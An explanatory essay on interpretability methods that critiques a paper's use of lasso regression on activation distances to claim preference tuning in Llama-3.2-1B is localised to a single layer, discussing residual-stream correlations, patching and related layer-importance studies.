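# How far to trust sparse regression on which layers fine-tuning changes

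## Layers, fine-tuning and the lasso

Developers first pretrain a language model on a very large body of text, which teaches it to continue text plausibly. They then fine-tune it, which means training it further on a smaller, more carefully chosen set of examples, so that it answers questions, follows instructions and refuses some requests. Interpretability researchers study what happens inside such models, including where fine-tuning acts. Because a language model is a stack of layers, they often answer with a list of layers, and sometimes with a single layer.

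Sparse regression is one way to get such a list. The researcher runs the same prompts through the model before and after fine-tuning, measures how much each layer's internal activity has changed, and fits a regression that predicts some measure of behaviour from those changes. If the regression is a lasso, it sets many of its coefficients to exactly zero, and the researcher may then read the few remaining layers as the place where the training had its effect. Chaudhury (2025), in *Alignment Is Localized*, arrived at one layer out of sixteen this way. How far to trust such a result depends on which layers' effects the regression can separate, which depends first on how the layers are connected.

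### The residual stream

A transformer, the architecture behind most current language models, cuts text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a vector, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers. Each layer takes the current vector as input, computes something from it, and adds the result back. With h for the vector and f for the layer's computation, layer k does this:

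hₖ = hₖ₋₁ + fₖ(hₖ₋₁)

The computation also uses the vectors of earlier tokens, through a component called attention. The running vector is called the residual stream. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) points out that the stream at any depth is the sum of the original token vector and the outputs of all the layers so far, and that what one layer adds stays in the stream unless a later layer removes it.

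Call the network before fine-tuning the base model and the same network afterwards the tuned model. The two have the same architecture, so one can subtract the base model's stream from the tuned model's at any layer. The length of that difference on one input is the activation distance:

dₖ = ‖hₖ(tuned) − hₖ(base)‖

The difference is usually taken at the last token of the text. Because layers add to the residual stream rather than replace it, the difference after layer 8 is the difference after layer 7 plus layer 8's contribution. Distances at neighbouring layers therefore tend to rise and fall together from prompt to prompt, though how closely has to be measured.

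The fine-tuning discussed here is preference tuning, which trains a model on human judgements of which of two responses is better. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare answers, and a second network, the reward model, learns to predict their choices. Reinforcement learning then trains the language model to produce answers that score higher, with a penalty for drifting too far from its starting point. Direct preference optimization (DPO) skips the reward model and trains the language model directly on the pairs, making the preferred answer more probable relative to the rejected one. DPO uses less memory than RLHF, but the two methods do not produce equivalent models in practice, according to the survey *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026).

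An activation distance shows that two runs differ, but not whether the difference affects the output. Activation patching tests whether it does. *PatchLens* (2026) explains the method with two prompts. A model completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris" and "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". The experimenter runs both prompts, then reruns the Colosseum prompt, replacing the activation at one layer and position with the one from the Eiffel Tower run. If the output moves towards "Paris", the difference in that activation is enough to affect the answer. To compare a base and a tuned model, the experimenter keeps the prompt fixed and takes the replacement activation from the other model.

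### Four meanings of "where"

"Fine-tuning acts at layer 8" could mean that layer 8 is where the weights changed, where the activations differ, or where transplanting the tuned activations changes behaviour. It could also mean that training layer 8 alone would have been enough. Some of these claims can be true while others are false, even in a network with only three layers.

Suppose a network's residual stream holds three numbers: the input x, a scratch value and an answer. The stream starts at (x, 0, 0), and the network outputs the final value of the answer. Layer 1 adds w₁ times the input to the scratch value. Layer 2 adds w₂ times the scratch value to the answer. Layer 3 adds w₃ times the input to the answer. In the base model all three weights are 0, so the network always outputs 0. Fine-tuning then raises w₁ and w₂ to 1 and leaves w₃ at 0, so the network outputs its input.

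| | After layer 1 | After layer 2 | After layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | (x, 0, 0) | (x, 0, 0) | (x, 0, 0) |
| Tuned model | (x, x, 0) | (x, x, x) | (x, x, x) |

Fine-tuning changed the weights in layers 1 and 2. The activations differ after all three layers, since layer 3 passes on what it receives. Copying the tuned model's stream into the base model after layer 1 doesn't affect the answer, because the scratch slot now holds x but the base model's layer 2 multiplies it by 0. After layer 2 or layer 3, the copied stream already contains the right answer, so patching points to layers 2 and 3. In the base model, only layer 3 can be trained alone to produce the same behaviour, because w₃ = 1 copies the input straight into the answer. Training only layer 1 or only layer 2 leaves the answer at 0.

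The patching result also depends on the direction of the patch. Copying the base model's stream into the tuned model after layer 1 reduces the answer to 0, which adds layer 1 to the list. The example is artificial, because gradient descent from exact zeros would have changed only w₃. But any weights with w₁w₂ + w₃ = 1 give the same behaviour, and training from small nonzero values could end at many of them.

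In real networks too, the layers that change most can differ from those where training helps most. Zhao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *A Layer-wise Analysis of Supervised Fine-Tuning*, studied fine-tuning on example answers, without preferences. In the open model OLMo2-13B, the size of the weight change rose from about 0.05 in the early layers to over 0.10 in the last, and across their models the base and tuned activations also diverged most near the top. When they divided OLMo2-7B into five equal blocks and trained small add-on matrices in only the second block, accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, reached 37.5%, against 28% when they spread roughly the same number of trainable parameters over all the layers. In the 1B model, training only the top block gave 13.5%, against 19% for all layers.

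Preference tuning may need a different set of layers again. Zhu, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Flexible Realignment of Language Models*, ran DPO on Llama-3.1-8B with all but one layer frozen. Training only the bottom layer raised the model's win rate on Arena-Hard, a benchmark of chat prompts, from 3.6% to 24.8%, close to the 26.2% from full DPO. Training only the top layer raised it to 8.2%. This is good evidence that the bottom layer can produce nearly all of the gain by itself, but much weaker evidence that it does so when every layer is trained. A change at the bottom passes through all the later layers, so a small adjustment there can make use of what they already compute.

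Real models also have a counterpart to the toy network's layer 2, which has an effect only if layer 1 has changed as well. In *Same Targets, Different Computation*, Zhou (2026) replaced the later layers of five base models, roughly the last 40%, with those of their instruction-tuned versions. This raised the score of the tuned model's preferred token, relative to the base model's preferred token, by 0.76 logits (the raw units in which a model scores tokens) when the earlier layers came from the base model, and by 2.44 when they came from the tuned one. Most of the later layers' effect therefore depended on changes in the earlier layers. In OpenMath2, a mathematics model, however, the later layers added about as much with the base model's early layers (3.43 logits) as with the tuned model's (3.28).

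Patching activations cannot settle which weights hold a new skill, because a component may matter only by collecting a signal that earlier weights produced. *Weight Patching* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) therefore moved weights from the tuned model into the base model, one attention head or neuron at a time. For instruction following, it traced the likely sources to shallow components, with heads in the middle layers gathering and routing the signal and later components turning it into output. Patching activations alone might well have identified the middle layers as the source.

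### How the lasso reaches zero

A regression on activation distances starts from the second of these meanings, where the activations differ, and asks which differences go along with behaviour. Let yᵢ be the behavioural measure on prompt i, and xᵢⱼ the activation distance at layer j on that prompt, standardised so that each layer's distances have mean 0 and variance 1. With n prompts and p layers, and y centred at 0, the lasso picks the coefficients b₁ to bₚ that minimise

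(1/2n) Σᵢ (yᵢ − b₁xᵢ₁ − … − bₚxᵢₚ)² + λ(|b₁| + … + |bₚ|)

The first part of the lasso objective is the squared prediction error. The second is the total size of the coefficients multiplied by λ, the penalty level.

With a single predictor, the solution can be worked out by hand, as Friedman, Hastie and colleagues (2007) do in *Pathwise coordinate optimization*. If β is the coefficient that ordinary least squares would give and b is the lasso coefficient, the quantity to minimise is, up to a constant, ½(b − β)² + λ|b|. When β is positive, the slope for positive b is b − β + λ, which is zero at b = β − λ, so the penalty reduces the coefficient by a fixed amount λ. If β is smaller than λ, that point lies below zero, where the slope formula no longer holds, and the minimum is at exactly b = 0. With λ = 0.2, a coefficient of 0.5 becomes 0.3 and a coefficient of 0.15 becomes 0. Negative coefficients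 move up towards zero in the same way.

Ridge regression, an older method, penalizes the squares of the coefficients. Its pull toward zero weakens as a coefficient shrinks, so coefficients approach zero without reaching it. The lasso exerts the same force on every nonzero coefficient, which is why it removes predictors altogether (Hesterberg, Choi and colleagues, 2008, *Least angle and ℓ1 penalized regression*).

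The same feature causes trouble when two predictors are nearly identical. Their joint prediction then depends almost entirely on the sum of their coefficients. Suppose that sum is 0.4. The ridge penalty is 0.4² + 0² = 0.16 if one predictor has the whole coefficient and 0.2² + 0.2² = 0.08 if it is split equally, so ridge regression splits it. The lasso penalty is 0.4 either way, so whichever predictor fits slightly better in this sample tends to get the whole coefficient.

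Suppose two standardised predictors correlate at 0.95, and only the first affects the outcome, with a coefficient of 0.5. If we ignore noise for now, regressing the outcome on the second predictor alone still gives a coefficient of 0.95 × 0.5 = 0.475, because the two predictors are almost the same. The lasso with λ = 0.1 shrinks the first predictor's coefficient to 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.4. Regressing the residual on the second predictor then gives 0.475 − 0.95 × 0.4 = 0.095. This is only 0.005 below λ, but it is enough for the lasso to correctly set the second predictor's coefficient to zero.

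In the same two-predictor problem with 80 prompts, normal noise with a standard deviation of 1 can easily overturn the margin. The lasso keeps only the right predictor in about 56% of samples, both in about 34%, and only the wrong one in about 10%. At a correlation of 0.99, it keeps only the wrong one in 29% of samples.

When the penalty is weak enough to let in both correlated predictors, their coefficients can grow quickly in opposite directions and largely cancel. Hesterberg and colleagues show this in data on 442 diabetes patients, where two blood measurements correlate at 0.90 and both enter the lasso late. Small changes in the data can change such coefficients a great deal while hardly changing the predictions for those patients.

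### What a zero means

With several predictors, Friedman and colleagues compute the lasso one predictor at a time. They fit each predictor to the part of the outcome that the others leave unexplained, shrink its coefficient toward zero by λ, and repeat until the coefficients stop changing. A zero coefficient therefore means that the predictor, given the others, doesn't improve prediction enough to outweigh the penalty. Such a predictor can still have an effect. In the samples where the lasso keeps only the wrong predictor, it sets the coefficient of the one predictor that has an effect to zero.

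The toy network is an extreme case of this. Its activation distances after the three layers are |x|, √2|x| and √2|x|, which are identical once standardised. A lasso could keep any one of the three and predict equally well, so a result that selects only layer 2 would not distinguish it from its neighbours. A layer can also get a zero coefficient because its distance doesn't vary. If tuning shifts a layer's activations by the same distance on every prompt, the regression can't use that distance for prediction, however much the shift matters to the output.

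The number of zeros depends on λ, which analysts usually choose by cross-validation. The analyst splits the data into, say, five parts, fits the lasso on four of them at each of many values of λ, and records the prediction error on the fifth. After each part has served once as the test set, the analyst averages the errors for each λ and picks the λ with the lowest average. Another common choice is the largest λ whose average error is within one standard error of that minimum, which accepts a slightly worse fit in exchange for a simpler model.

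The choice between these two rules can greatly change which predictors the lasso keeps. The course notes *Lasso Regression* give an example that predicts body fat from body measurements. The minimum-error penalty is 0.038 and keeps 11 predictors, while the one-standard-error penalty is 0.32 and keeps 4. The estimated squared errors are 17.0 and 18.3, so the second model uses seven fewer measurements and the difference in accuracy is within the noise of the estimate. Both rules choose the penalty by how well the lasso predicts new cases, and a near copy of the right predictor predicts almost as well as the right one.

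## The published claim that one layer of sixteen matters

Chaudhury's October 2025 paper is still the main published attempt to use a lasso on activation distances to find which layers preference tuning changes. Chaudhury chose the penalty by the minimum-error rule, and the lasso kept one of the sixteen layers. Chaudhury concludes that alignment, here meaning the tendency to favour responses people prefer, sits in "a single mid-layer bottleneck".

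### Eighty pairs, sixteen distances

The base model is Meta's *Llama-3.2-1B*, a small language model from September 2024, and the tuned model is its Instruct version. Both have 16 layers and split text into the same tokens. The prompts come from a dataset by the AI company Anthropic, in which people marked one of two responses to each prompt as better. Chaudhury sampled 80 of these pairs, some about helpfulness and some about avoiding harm.

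The behavioural measure is how strongly a model leans towards the preferred response y⁺ over the rejected response y⁻, given the prompt x:

margin = log p(y⁺ | x) − log p(y⁻ | x)

Chaudhury patched the tuned model's activations into the base model, one layer at a time, and recorded how much the margin changed. This change is the patch effect. Each prompt has 16 patch effects, one per layer.

Chaudhury regressed the patch effect on the activation distance at the final token for each of the 16 layers. The distances were standardised across prompts, and the patch effect was centred at 0 but not rescaled. scikit-learn's *LassoCV* fitted the lasso and chose the penalty level by five-fold cross-validation, from values between 0.0001 and 10. *LassoCV* divides the squared error by 2n, where n is the number of prompts. The paper's equation does not, so with 80 prompts a penalty level of 0.1 in the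 software corresponds to 16 in the equation.

Fifteen of the coefficients were 0.00, and the coefficient for layer 8 was −0.18. The paper numbers the layers from 0 to 15, so layer 8 is the ninth of the sixteen.

### The patching evidence

The claim rests on activation patching as well as the lasso. When Chaudhury patched the tuned model's activations into the base model, the margin rose, mostly in a range of middle layers. Early and late layers contributed little. Patching the base model's activations into the tuned model hardly changed the margin. These results suggest that the tuned model's middle-layer activations are enough to shift the base model's preferences. They are weaker evidence that the tuned model depends on those activations, because if it did, replacing them with the base model's should have lowered its margin. Patching a whole layer also carries over any changes from earlier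 layers.

Two control experiments gave effects near zero. In the first, Chaudhury replaced the base model's activations with random noise, which showed that not every disturbance raises the margin. In the second, Chaudhury replaced them with the base model's own activations, which should change nothing, so this control mainly tests the code. Neither control tests whether layer 8 matters more than layer 7.

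In another experiment, Chaudhury mixed base and tuned activations in varying proportions and found that the margin rose steadily with the tuned share. In a further test, the tuned model's activations on the preferred response raised the margin, its activations on the rejected response lowered it, and the difference between the two raised it. This is decent evidence that the activations carry information about which response is better. But the positive effects appeared "across layers", which fits a signal at many depths at least as well as a signal in one layer.

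The last experiment tested how many directions in activation space the effect needs. Chaudhury reduced the tuned activations at layer 9 to their four largest components and patched those in. The mean patch effect was 161.6, against 160.3 for the full activations. The text puts the four components' share of the variance at about 15%, but the table beside it gives a variance ratio of 0.986. If the share is 15%, the effect is confined to a few directions, but if it is 98.6%, the patch replaced almost everything and should work about as well as the full patch. Chaudhury also took the components from the tuned activations rather than from the difference between the tuned and base activations, so they describe the tuned model's activity in general, including the parts that fine-tuning left unchanged.

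This experiment's table is for layer 9, and the lasso gave layer 9 a coefficient of 0.00. Unless the table counts layers from 1, the lasso dropped a layer with a mean patch effect of 160. The two results don't contradict each other, because the analyses measure different things. Patching measures the average effect. The regression centres the outcome, which removes the average, and is used to find which distances predict the variation from prompt to prompt.

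The lasso and the patching experiment use the same 80 prompts, and the lasso's outcome comes from the patching experiment. The match between the lasso and the patching peak is therefore weaker support than Chaudhury suggests by calling the two convergent evidence. The match could also be luck. If the peak is four layers wide, a layer drawn at random from the sixteen would land in it a quarter of the time.

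### Reading a coefficient of −0.18

The coefficient for layer 8 is negative, so prompts with more change at that layer show smaller gains. This is a problem for the simplest version of the claim, that layer 8 is where tuning made the model favour better responses, because one would then expect larger gains. Chaudhury does not discuss the negative sign.

Activation distance measures how far the activations moved but not in which direction, so the largest movements might come from prompts where tuning changed the tone or format of the answer without benefiting the preferred response. That would explain the sign, but it would also make distance a poor measure of how much preference learning happened at a layer.

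The coefficient's size is also hard to interpret. The outcome keeps its original units, so −0.18 means that a prompt whose layer 8 distance is one standard deviation above average has a predicted patch effect 0.18 lower. If the outcome is in the same units as the mean patch effect of 160, that is about 0.1% of the mean. However, the lasso has shrunk this coefficient toward zero, and Chaudhury does not report the penalty level.

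One can work out what the missing number would reveal. Let cⱼ be the slope from an ordinary regression of the outcome on layer j's distance alone. If only layer 8 survives, and its coefficient is negative, then the lasso has moved its slope towards zero by exactly λ:

c₈ = −0.18 − λ

Layer 7 stays out as long as the slope that remains after accounting for layer 8 is no larger than λ in absolute value. With r for the correlation between the two layers' distances, the condition is

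|c₇ + 0.18r| ≤ λ

So c₇ can be as low as −λ − 0.18r. The table uses r = 0.95 as an illustration and shows how close the two layers could be at three penalty levels from the range the software searched.

| Penalty level λ | Slope for layer 8 alone | Steepest negative slope layer 7 could have |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | −0.28 | −0.271 |
| 1 | −1.18 | −1.171 |
| 10 | −10.18 | −10.171 |

The gap is 0.009 in every row. That is about 3% of layer 8's slope at a penalty level of 0.1 and less than 0.1% at a penalty level of 10. The published coefficients are therefore compatible both with layer 7 predicting the outcome almost exactly as well as layer 8 and with layer 7 predicting nothing.

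Chaudhury had results that could distinguish these cases. The methods section describes fitting a separate regression for each layer, with that layer's distance as the only predictor. If those regressions use the same outcome as the lasso, their slopes are exactly c₀ to c₁₅. The paper presents them, together with the lasso, as showing a concentration in the middle layers, but it reports none of the sixteen results.

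The zeros in the table may not be exact, because a coefficient of 0.004 would appear as 0.00 at two decimal places. Chaudhury writes that only layer 8 has a "significant non-zero coefficient". In statistics, "significant" normally implies a test, but the paper contains no test, standard error or confidence interval, so the word could just mean that no other coefficient was large enough to notice. An ordinary test on layer 8 would be too lenient anyway, because the layer was chosen using the same data.

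The paper also reports no measure of fit, such as the share of variance explained or the cross-validated error compared with always predicting the mean. Without one, it's unclear whether layer 8 predicts the outcome at all. If the patch effects had a standard deviation of 50 across prompts, the correlation between layer 8's distance and the outcome would be about 10.18/50, or 0.20, even at the largest penalty level, and the layer would explain 4% of the variance. With 80 prompts, a correlation has to reach about 0.22 to pass the usual 5% test, even for a layer chosen in advance. If the standard deviation were 20, the same slope would mean a correlation of 0.51, which would be hard to attribute to chance. The paper gives neither the penalty level nor the standard deviation.

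### An unclear outcome and a mixed training history

A regression needs one outcome per prompt, but patching produces sixteen, one for each layer. Chaudhury does not specify which of these the lasso used, or whether it used an average. If the outcome was the effect of patching layer 8, the regression was biased towards layer 8, because the size of the difference at a layer limits how much a patch there can do. If it was the average over all layers, the result applies to a typical patch and is little guide to a patch at any particular layer. The paper also uses the same symbol for the margin and the change in the margin, and it describes the outcome of the single-layer regressions as the margin. If the lasso also used the margin, its outcome had nothing to do with patching.

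Response length may also confound the result. The log-probability of a response is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens, so longer responses can have larger margins and larger patch effects. A mean effect of 160 is plausible only for such sums. In natural logarithms, it would multiply the odds of the preferred response against the rejected one by about 10⁶⁹. Chaudhury does not mention dividing by length, and length is not among the predictors. If long responses also tend to end in a state where the two models differ less at layer 8, the lasso could attribute the effect of length to that layer.

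The model pair also doesn't isolate one kind of training. In the methods section, Chaudhury describes the Instruct model as the product of supervised fine-tuning, meaning training on example answers, but elsewhere calls it the DPO model. According to Meta, the Instruct model went through several rounds of training, each with supervised fine-tuning, rejection sampling (generating many answers and keeping the best for further training) and DPO. Both descriptions are therefore partly right, but the difference between the two models reflects everything Meta did after pretraining. Much of that difference probably comes from learning to answer questions instead of continuing the text. Isolating preference tuning would require comparing a model just before DPO with the same model just after.

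Chaudhury acknowledges that the experiments cover one model family and a subset of one dataset, test only linear interventions on one layer at a time, and might give different results for other architectures or more varied prompts. Chaudhury also restricts the finding about layer 8 to this model pair and this small sample, and the abstract claims localization "at least for some language models". The limitations section does not mention the correlation between layers, or the chance that another 80 prompts would have selected a different layer.

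### A regression small enough to check

Researchers often use the lasso when they have more predictors than observations, as in genetics, because ordinary least squares then has no unique solution. This study had 80 observations and 16 predictors, so ordinary least squares could have estimated all sixteen coefficients and their standard errors, with 63 degrees of freedom left after the intercept. If neighbouring layers carry nearly the same information, those standard errors would be large, and readers would see that the data cannot separate the layers. The lasso gives only a single number for layer 8 and zeros for its neighbours, so readers cannot see this uncertainty.

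Sixteen layers have only 2¹⁶ = 65,536 possible subsets, so a laptop can fit a regression to every one within minutes. Even the 16 single-layer models and the 120 two-layer models would be informative. The claim would be much stronger if layer 8 alone predicted held-out prompts much better than any other layer. If layers 6 to 10 all predicted about equally well, the paper should report that range instead. The best subset can still change from sample to sample, as the lasso's choice can, but searching all subsets shows how many others fit nearly as well.

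The method imposes sparsity, so the result isn't evidence that alignment is sparse. If all sixteen layers had small, equal effects and their distances were highly correlated, a lasso with a strong enough penalty would still keep only one or two of them.

### Other ways of picking a few layers

No other paper seems to have replicated Chaudhury's result by December 2026, or to have used a lasso on activation distances to find which layers fine-tuning changes. Other methods do give each layer a score or weight and keep the layers with the highest values, and most of them aim to make fine-tuning more efficient. *FLoE* (2025), for example, scores layers by how much they need to adapt and adds trainable parameters only to the highest-scoring ones.

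The most similar method comes from Shi, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Layer Significance in LLM Alignment*. They fine-tuned a model on example answers. Then they froze the result, multiplied each layer's weight change by a number between 0 and 1, and adjusted those numbers to minimize the model's loss. A layer should end up with a low number if the model doesn't need its change. They count each weight matrix as a layer, so their 7-billion-parameter models have 225 layers.

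Shi and colleagues measured how stable their selection was, which Chaudhury did not. They counted the top 75% of matrices as important and compared the sets by their Jaccard similarity, which is the number of matrices in both sets divided by the number in either. The similarity was about 0.9 across three training datasets and across random seeds, and 0.70 between Llama 2-7B and Mistral-7B. Two sets that each contain three quarters of the matrices must overlap, and two random sets of that size would have a similarity of about 0.60. The similarity across datasets is well above that, but the similarity between the two models is only slightly above it.

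They also tested the ranking by using it to choose which matrices to train. Freezing the lowest-ranked quarter of the matrices in Llama 2-7B during fine-tuning raised its score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, from 44.58 to 45.78. Freezing the same number at random gave 44.23 and 43.98 in two tries. In Mistral-7B, training only the top 30% matched training everything on a benchmark of conversations (4.75 against 4.68 out of 10), but training only the top 10% scored lower, at 4.39. So training a large minority of the matrices may be enough, but nothing in these results suggests that a single layer is decisive. Their training used example answers rather than preference pairs, though, so these results don't directly contradict Chaudhury.

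Other rankings place the most important layers at different depths. *Mechanistic Insights into LoRA* (2026) scores layers by a form of patching. The first 10–15% of layers ranked among the top five in every model family tested, including in a 3-billion-parameter model from the same family as Chaudhury's. In a 16-layer model, those would be roughly layers 0 and 1. Layers at 30–60% of the depth, where layer 8 would fall, varied most in importance from task to task. The tasks were common-sense and mathematical problems, so the ranking may be different for preferences.

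*MENTIS* (2026) does look at alignment, and finds the layer where its measure of change peaks in four pairs of base and tuned models. The average peak was at about layer 30 in OLMo-2-7B and Tülu-3-8B, 20 in Llama-3.1-8B and 14 in Mistral-7B. Llama-3.1-8B is the model in this group related to Chaudhury's, and its peak had a standard deviation of 13.4 layers across prompts. The model has 32 layers, and peaks spread evenly over all of them would have a standard deviation of only about 9. Many prompts must therefore have peaked near the bottom or the top, so the average of 20 describes few of them. With peaks this spread out, a different sample of 80 prompts could easily give a different layer.

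*Two-Stage Regularization-Based Structured Pruning for LLMs* (2025) shrinks a model by removing whole layers. It gives each layer a weight that scales the layer's output, penalizes the sum of the absolute weights as the lasso does, and removes the layers with the lowest weights. When the researchers chose all the layers to remove in a single pass, the method often picked several in a row, and the model's performance dropped sharply. Removing one layer at a time and relearning the weights after each removal worked better. A likely reason is that neighbouring layers can partly replace each other, so each looks dispensable while the others are still there.

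## How strongly neighbouring layers are correlated

If one layer can partly replace its neighbour, their activations are probably similar, and several groups have measured how similar. The broadest recent study, *The Residual Stream's Effective Depth* (Gahtan, Galil and Bronstein, 2026), ran 10,000 passages of web text through sixteen open language models. It averaged each layer's residual stream over the tokens of a passage and compared every pair of layers within a model.

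The similarity score is centred kernel alignment (CKA), which runs from 0 to 1. It is high when two layers vary in the same way from passage to passage, and rotation and overall scale do not affect it. If each layer produced a single number per passage, CKA would be the square of the ordinary correlation between the two layers' numbers.

Gahtan and colleagues combine these scores into one number per model, the effective depth. With L layers, and ϱ(k) for the mean CKA between layers that are k apart, it is

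D = L / (1 + 2 Σₖ (1 − k/L) ϱ(k)), with k running from 1 to L − 1

The scores for every pair of layers form an L-by-L table, with 1s on the diagonal where each layer is compared with itself. The effective depth is 1 divided by the average entry in this table. It is L if the layers have nothing in common, because the average is then 1/L, and 1 if all the layers are identical.

| Model | Layers | Effective depth | Reference value | Mean CKA of adjacent layers |
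|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2-1B | 16 | 1.12 | 1.88 | 0.972 |
| Pythia-1B | 16 | 1.46 | 1.88 | 0.914 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 32 | 1.47 | 1.94 | 0.964 |
| Gemma-3-12b | 48 | 2.30 | 1.96 | 0.910 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 64 | 1.34 | 1.97 | 0.973 |

The seven models with at least 7 billion parameters have 32 to 64 layers, but their effective depth was between 1.15 and 2.30. The study did not include Chaudhury's Llama-3.2-1B, which has 16 layers, but it did include two other 16-layer models, OLMo-2-1B and Pythia-1B.

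Gahtan and colleagues warn against concluding from its low effective depth that OLMo-2-1B wastes most of its layers. A layer can do important work while changing the residual stream only slightly. The reference value in the table, 2L/(L+1), is the effective depth of a model whose L layers all add equally large and completely unrelated updates, and it is below 2 for any number of layers. OLMo-2-1B with random weights, before any training, has an effective depth of about 1.19, so the low figure comes mostly from the architecture.

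Fifteen of the sixteen models fell below the reference value, largely because real updates resemble each other. The exception, Gemma-3-12b, has unusually large activations at the start of each text. When Gahtan and colleagues scaled every token's vector to the same length before averaging, Gemma fell below the reference value too. In the three models they checked, instruction tuning changed the ratio of effective depth to number of layers by at most 0.002.

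Earlier studies found similar patterns with simpler measures. *Residual Stream Analysis with Multi-Layer SAEs* (Lawson, Farnik and colleagues, 2024) found that the cosine similarity of adjacent layers (1 if two vectors point the same way, 0 if they are perpendicular) rises with model size. *Tracing Representation Progression* (Jiang, Zhou and Zhu, 2024) found that in image models, similarity increases steadily as two layers get closer. *Transformer Dynamics* (Fernando and Guitchounts, 2025) followed individual coordinates of the residual stream in Llama 3.1 8B across 1,000 texts. Even in the earliest layers, a coordinate's values before and after a step correlated at more than 0.8.

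The similarity varies with depth. *Inverse Depth Scaling From Most Layers Being Similar* (Liu, Kangaslahti and colleagues, 2026) reports that the first and last layers of Pythia-410m rotate the residual stream by nearly a right angle, while most middle layers rotate it by about 0.45 radians, a cosine similarity of 0.90. *Layer-Informed Fine-Tuning via Three-Stage Functional Segmentation of LLMs* (2026) reports similarities above 0.95 for some late layers.

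### Why the correlation is built in

Much of this similarity follows from addition. Take one coordinate of the stream, ignore its starting value, and suppose that each layer adds an independent update with the same variance v. After layer i the coordinate is a sum of i updates, so its variance is iv. After a later layer j it is the same sum plus further updates that have nothing to do with it, so the covariance of the two values is also iv. Their correlation is therefore

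iv / √(iv × jv) = √(i/j)

The correlation is 0.71 between layers 1 and 2, 0.94 between layers 8 and 9, and 0.97 between layers 15 and 16. Neighbouring layers become more correlated with depth because each update is a smaller share of the total. The correlation between layers 1 and 16 is only 0.25.

The reference value for effective depth comes from the same calculation. CKA is the square of this correlation, so it equals i/j for layers i < j. The scores of layer j with all earlier layers add up to (1 + 2 + … + (j−1))/j, or (j−1)/2. The average over the whole table is therefore (L+1)/(2L), and its reciprocal, 2L/(L+1), is the reference value.

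Real updates vary in size and depend on one another. *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* (Csordás, Manning and Potts, 2025) reports that in Llama 3.1 70B, the size of a layer's contribution relative to the residual stream drops sharply around the middle and recovers only in the last few layers. Smaller relative updates make neighbouring layers more similar, so the later layers of such a model should be especially hard to separate.

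Gahtan and colleagues compared updates from adjacent layers in six models and found mean CKA scores from 0.60 to 0.85. Liu and colleagues found large angles between neighbouring updates, which they read as weak correlation. Both results can be right, because CKA ignores the angle between the updates. Suppose layer 8 adds a large vector on some prompts and a small one on others, and layer 9 does the same in a perpendicular direction. The angle between the updates is then 90 degrees on every prompt, while their CKA is 1. A regression on activation distances ignores direction too, so the CKA result is more relevant here.

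### From activation vectors to activation distances

All these studies compare the activation vectors of one model at different layers. The lasso's predictors are distances between two models, and its results depend on how those distances vary across prompts. Activations can be very similar at neighbouring layers without the distances being highly correlated. Suppose the base and tuned streams both have length 100 and differ by a vector of length 5. The similarity between layers 7 and 8 of either model mostly reflects content that the two models share. Subtracting one model from the other removes that content, and the small difference that remains could be less similar between the two layers.

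But the remainder accumulates in the same way. If each layer's addition were independent, random and equally large, the squared distances at layers i and j would have a correlation of i/j, which is 0.89 for layers 8 and 9.

Tuning also affects a model's activations more on some prompts than on others, which can move the distances at many layers together. According to *Layers at Similar Depths Generate Similar Activations Across LLM Architectures* (2025), the base and tuned versions of Gemma-2-9B produce similar activations on web text but differ in the later layers on instructions. In *TuCo*, Nuti, Franzmeyer and Henriques (2025) calculated how much fine-tuning contributes to a model's processing of each prompt. In eight of nine models, this contribution was larger for a random chat than for a random piece of web text at least 89% of the time.

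Even a small overall difference between prompts can make distances at different layers strongly correlated. Suppose the distance that tuning moves the residual stream varies across prompts with a standard deviation of 10%, by the same proportion at every layer. The squared distances then vary by about 20%. In a stream with 2,048 independent dimensions, the random additions contribute only about 3%. The distances at layers 8 and 9 would correlate at more than 0.99, and those at layers 1 and 16 at about 0.98. Real activations have fewer independent dimensions, and some layers may respond only to certain prompts, so the true correlations could be much lower.

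The correlations between neighbouring layers have to be measured, and no published study seems to have done so for preference prompts. Chaudhury does not report correlations between the distances. The closest work may be *The Geometry of Emotion Representations Across Scale, Depth, and Instruction Tuning* (Hollowell, 2026), which compares how base and tuned Gemma 2 models represent 171 emotions. At all three model sizes, tuning disturbed the arrangement of the emotion vectors more in each successive third of the network, although the late rise in the largest model depended on its final layer. But each vector is an average over many stories, so these results can't show how distances vary from prompt to prompt.

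The correlations between layers can be computed from a table of activation distances with 80 rows, one per prompt, and 16 columns, one per layer. There are 120 pairs of layers. Chaudhury must already have had this table, because it is the input to the lasso, so computing the correlations would have taken one more line of code. With 80 prompts, they would also be fairly precise. A measured correlation of 0.95 has a 95% confidence interval from about 0.92 to 0.97.

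The correlations would be worth computing separately for prompts about helpfulness and prompts about avoiding harm. If tuning moves one group further at every layer, pooling the two groups raises all the correlations, even if the layers are less closely related within each group. The same goes for short and long responses.

### When an early change reaches later layers

If fine-tuning changed only the weights of layer 5, the activation distances would be zero at layers 1 to 4 and generally positive at every layer from 5 onwards, because the later layers pass the change on.

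*Hard or Just Unreached?* (2026) describes an experiment that replaced the last token's stream at layer 26 of Qwen-2.5-3B with a random vector. On 100 mathematics problems, the distance from an undisturbed run averaged 122 at layer 26 and reached 467 at layer 35. The length of the undisturbed stream also grew, from 86 to 309, so the two increased roughly in proportion. Replacing the whole vector is much more drastic than fine-tuning, and a smaller change might fade, but there is no reason to expect later layers to remove it.

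A lasso's selection of layer 8 may therefore reflect a change that training made at layer 5. The distance at layer 8 could even be the better predictor, if the layers in between amplify the part of the change that affects the output. For the same reason, the large differences in the late layers of Gemma-2-9B don't show that tuning mainly changed those layers.

One possible remedy is to regress on what each layer adds. The simplest version replaces each distance with its increase over the previous layer, dₖ − dₖ₋₁. Ordinary least squares would make exactly the same predictions as before, because the increases contain the same information. The lasso would not, because the change of predictors also changes which explanations count as sparse. If the outcome depends on the distance at layer 8 alone, then

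b d₈ = b d₁ + b(d₂ − d₁) + … + b(d₈ − d₇)

so one coefficient becomes eight equal ones. If it depends only on the increase at layer 8, a regression on the original distances needs two opposite coefficients, for layers 7 and 8. Two lassos on the same data could thus name different layers while predicting about equally well.

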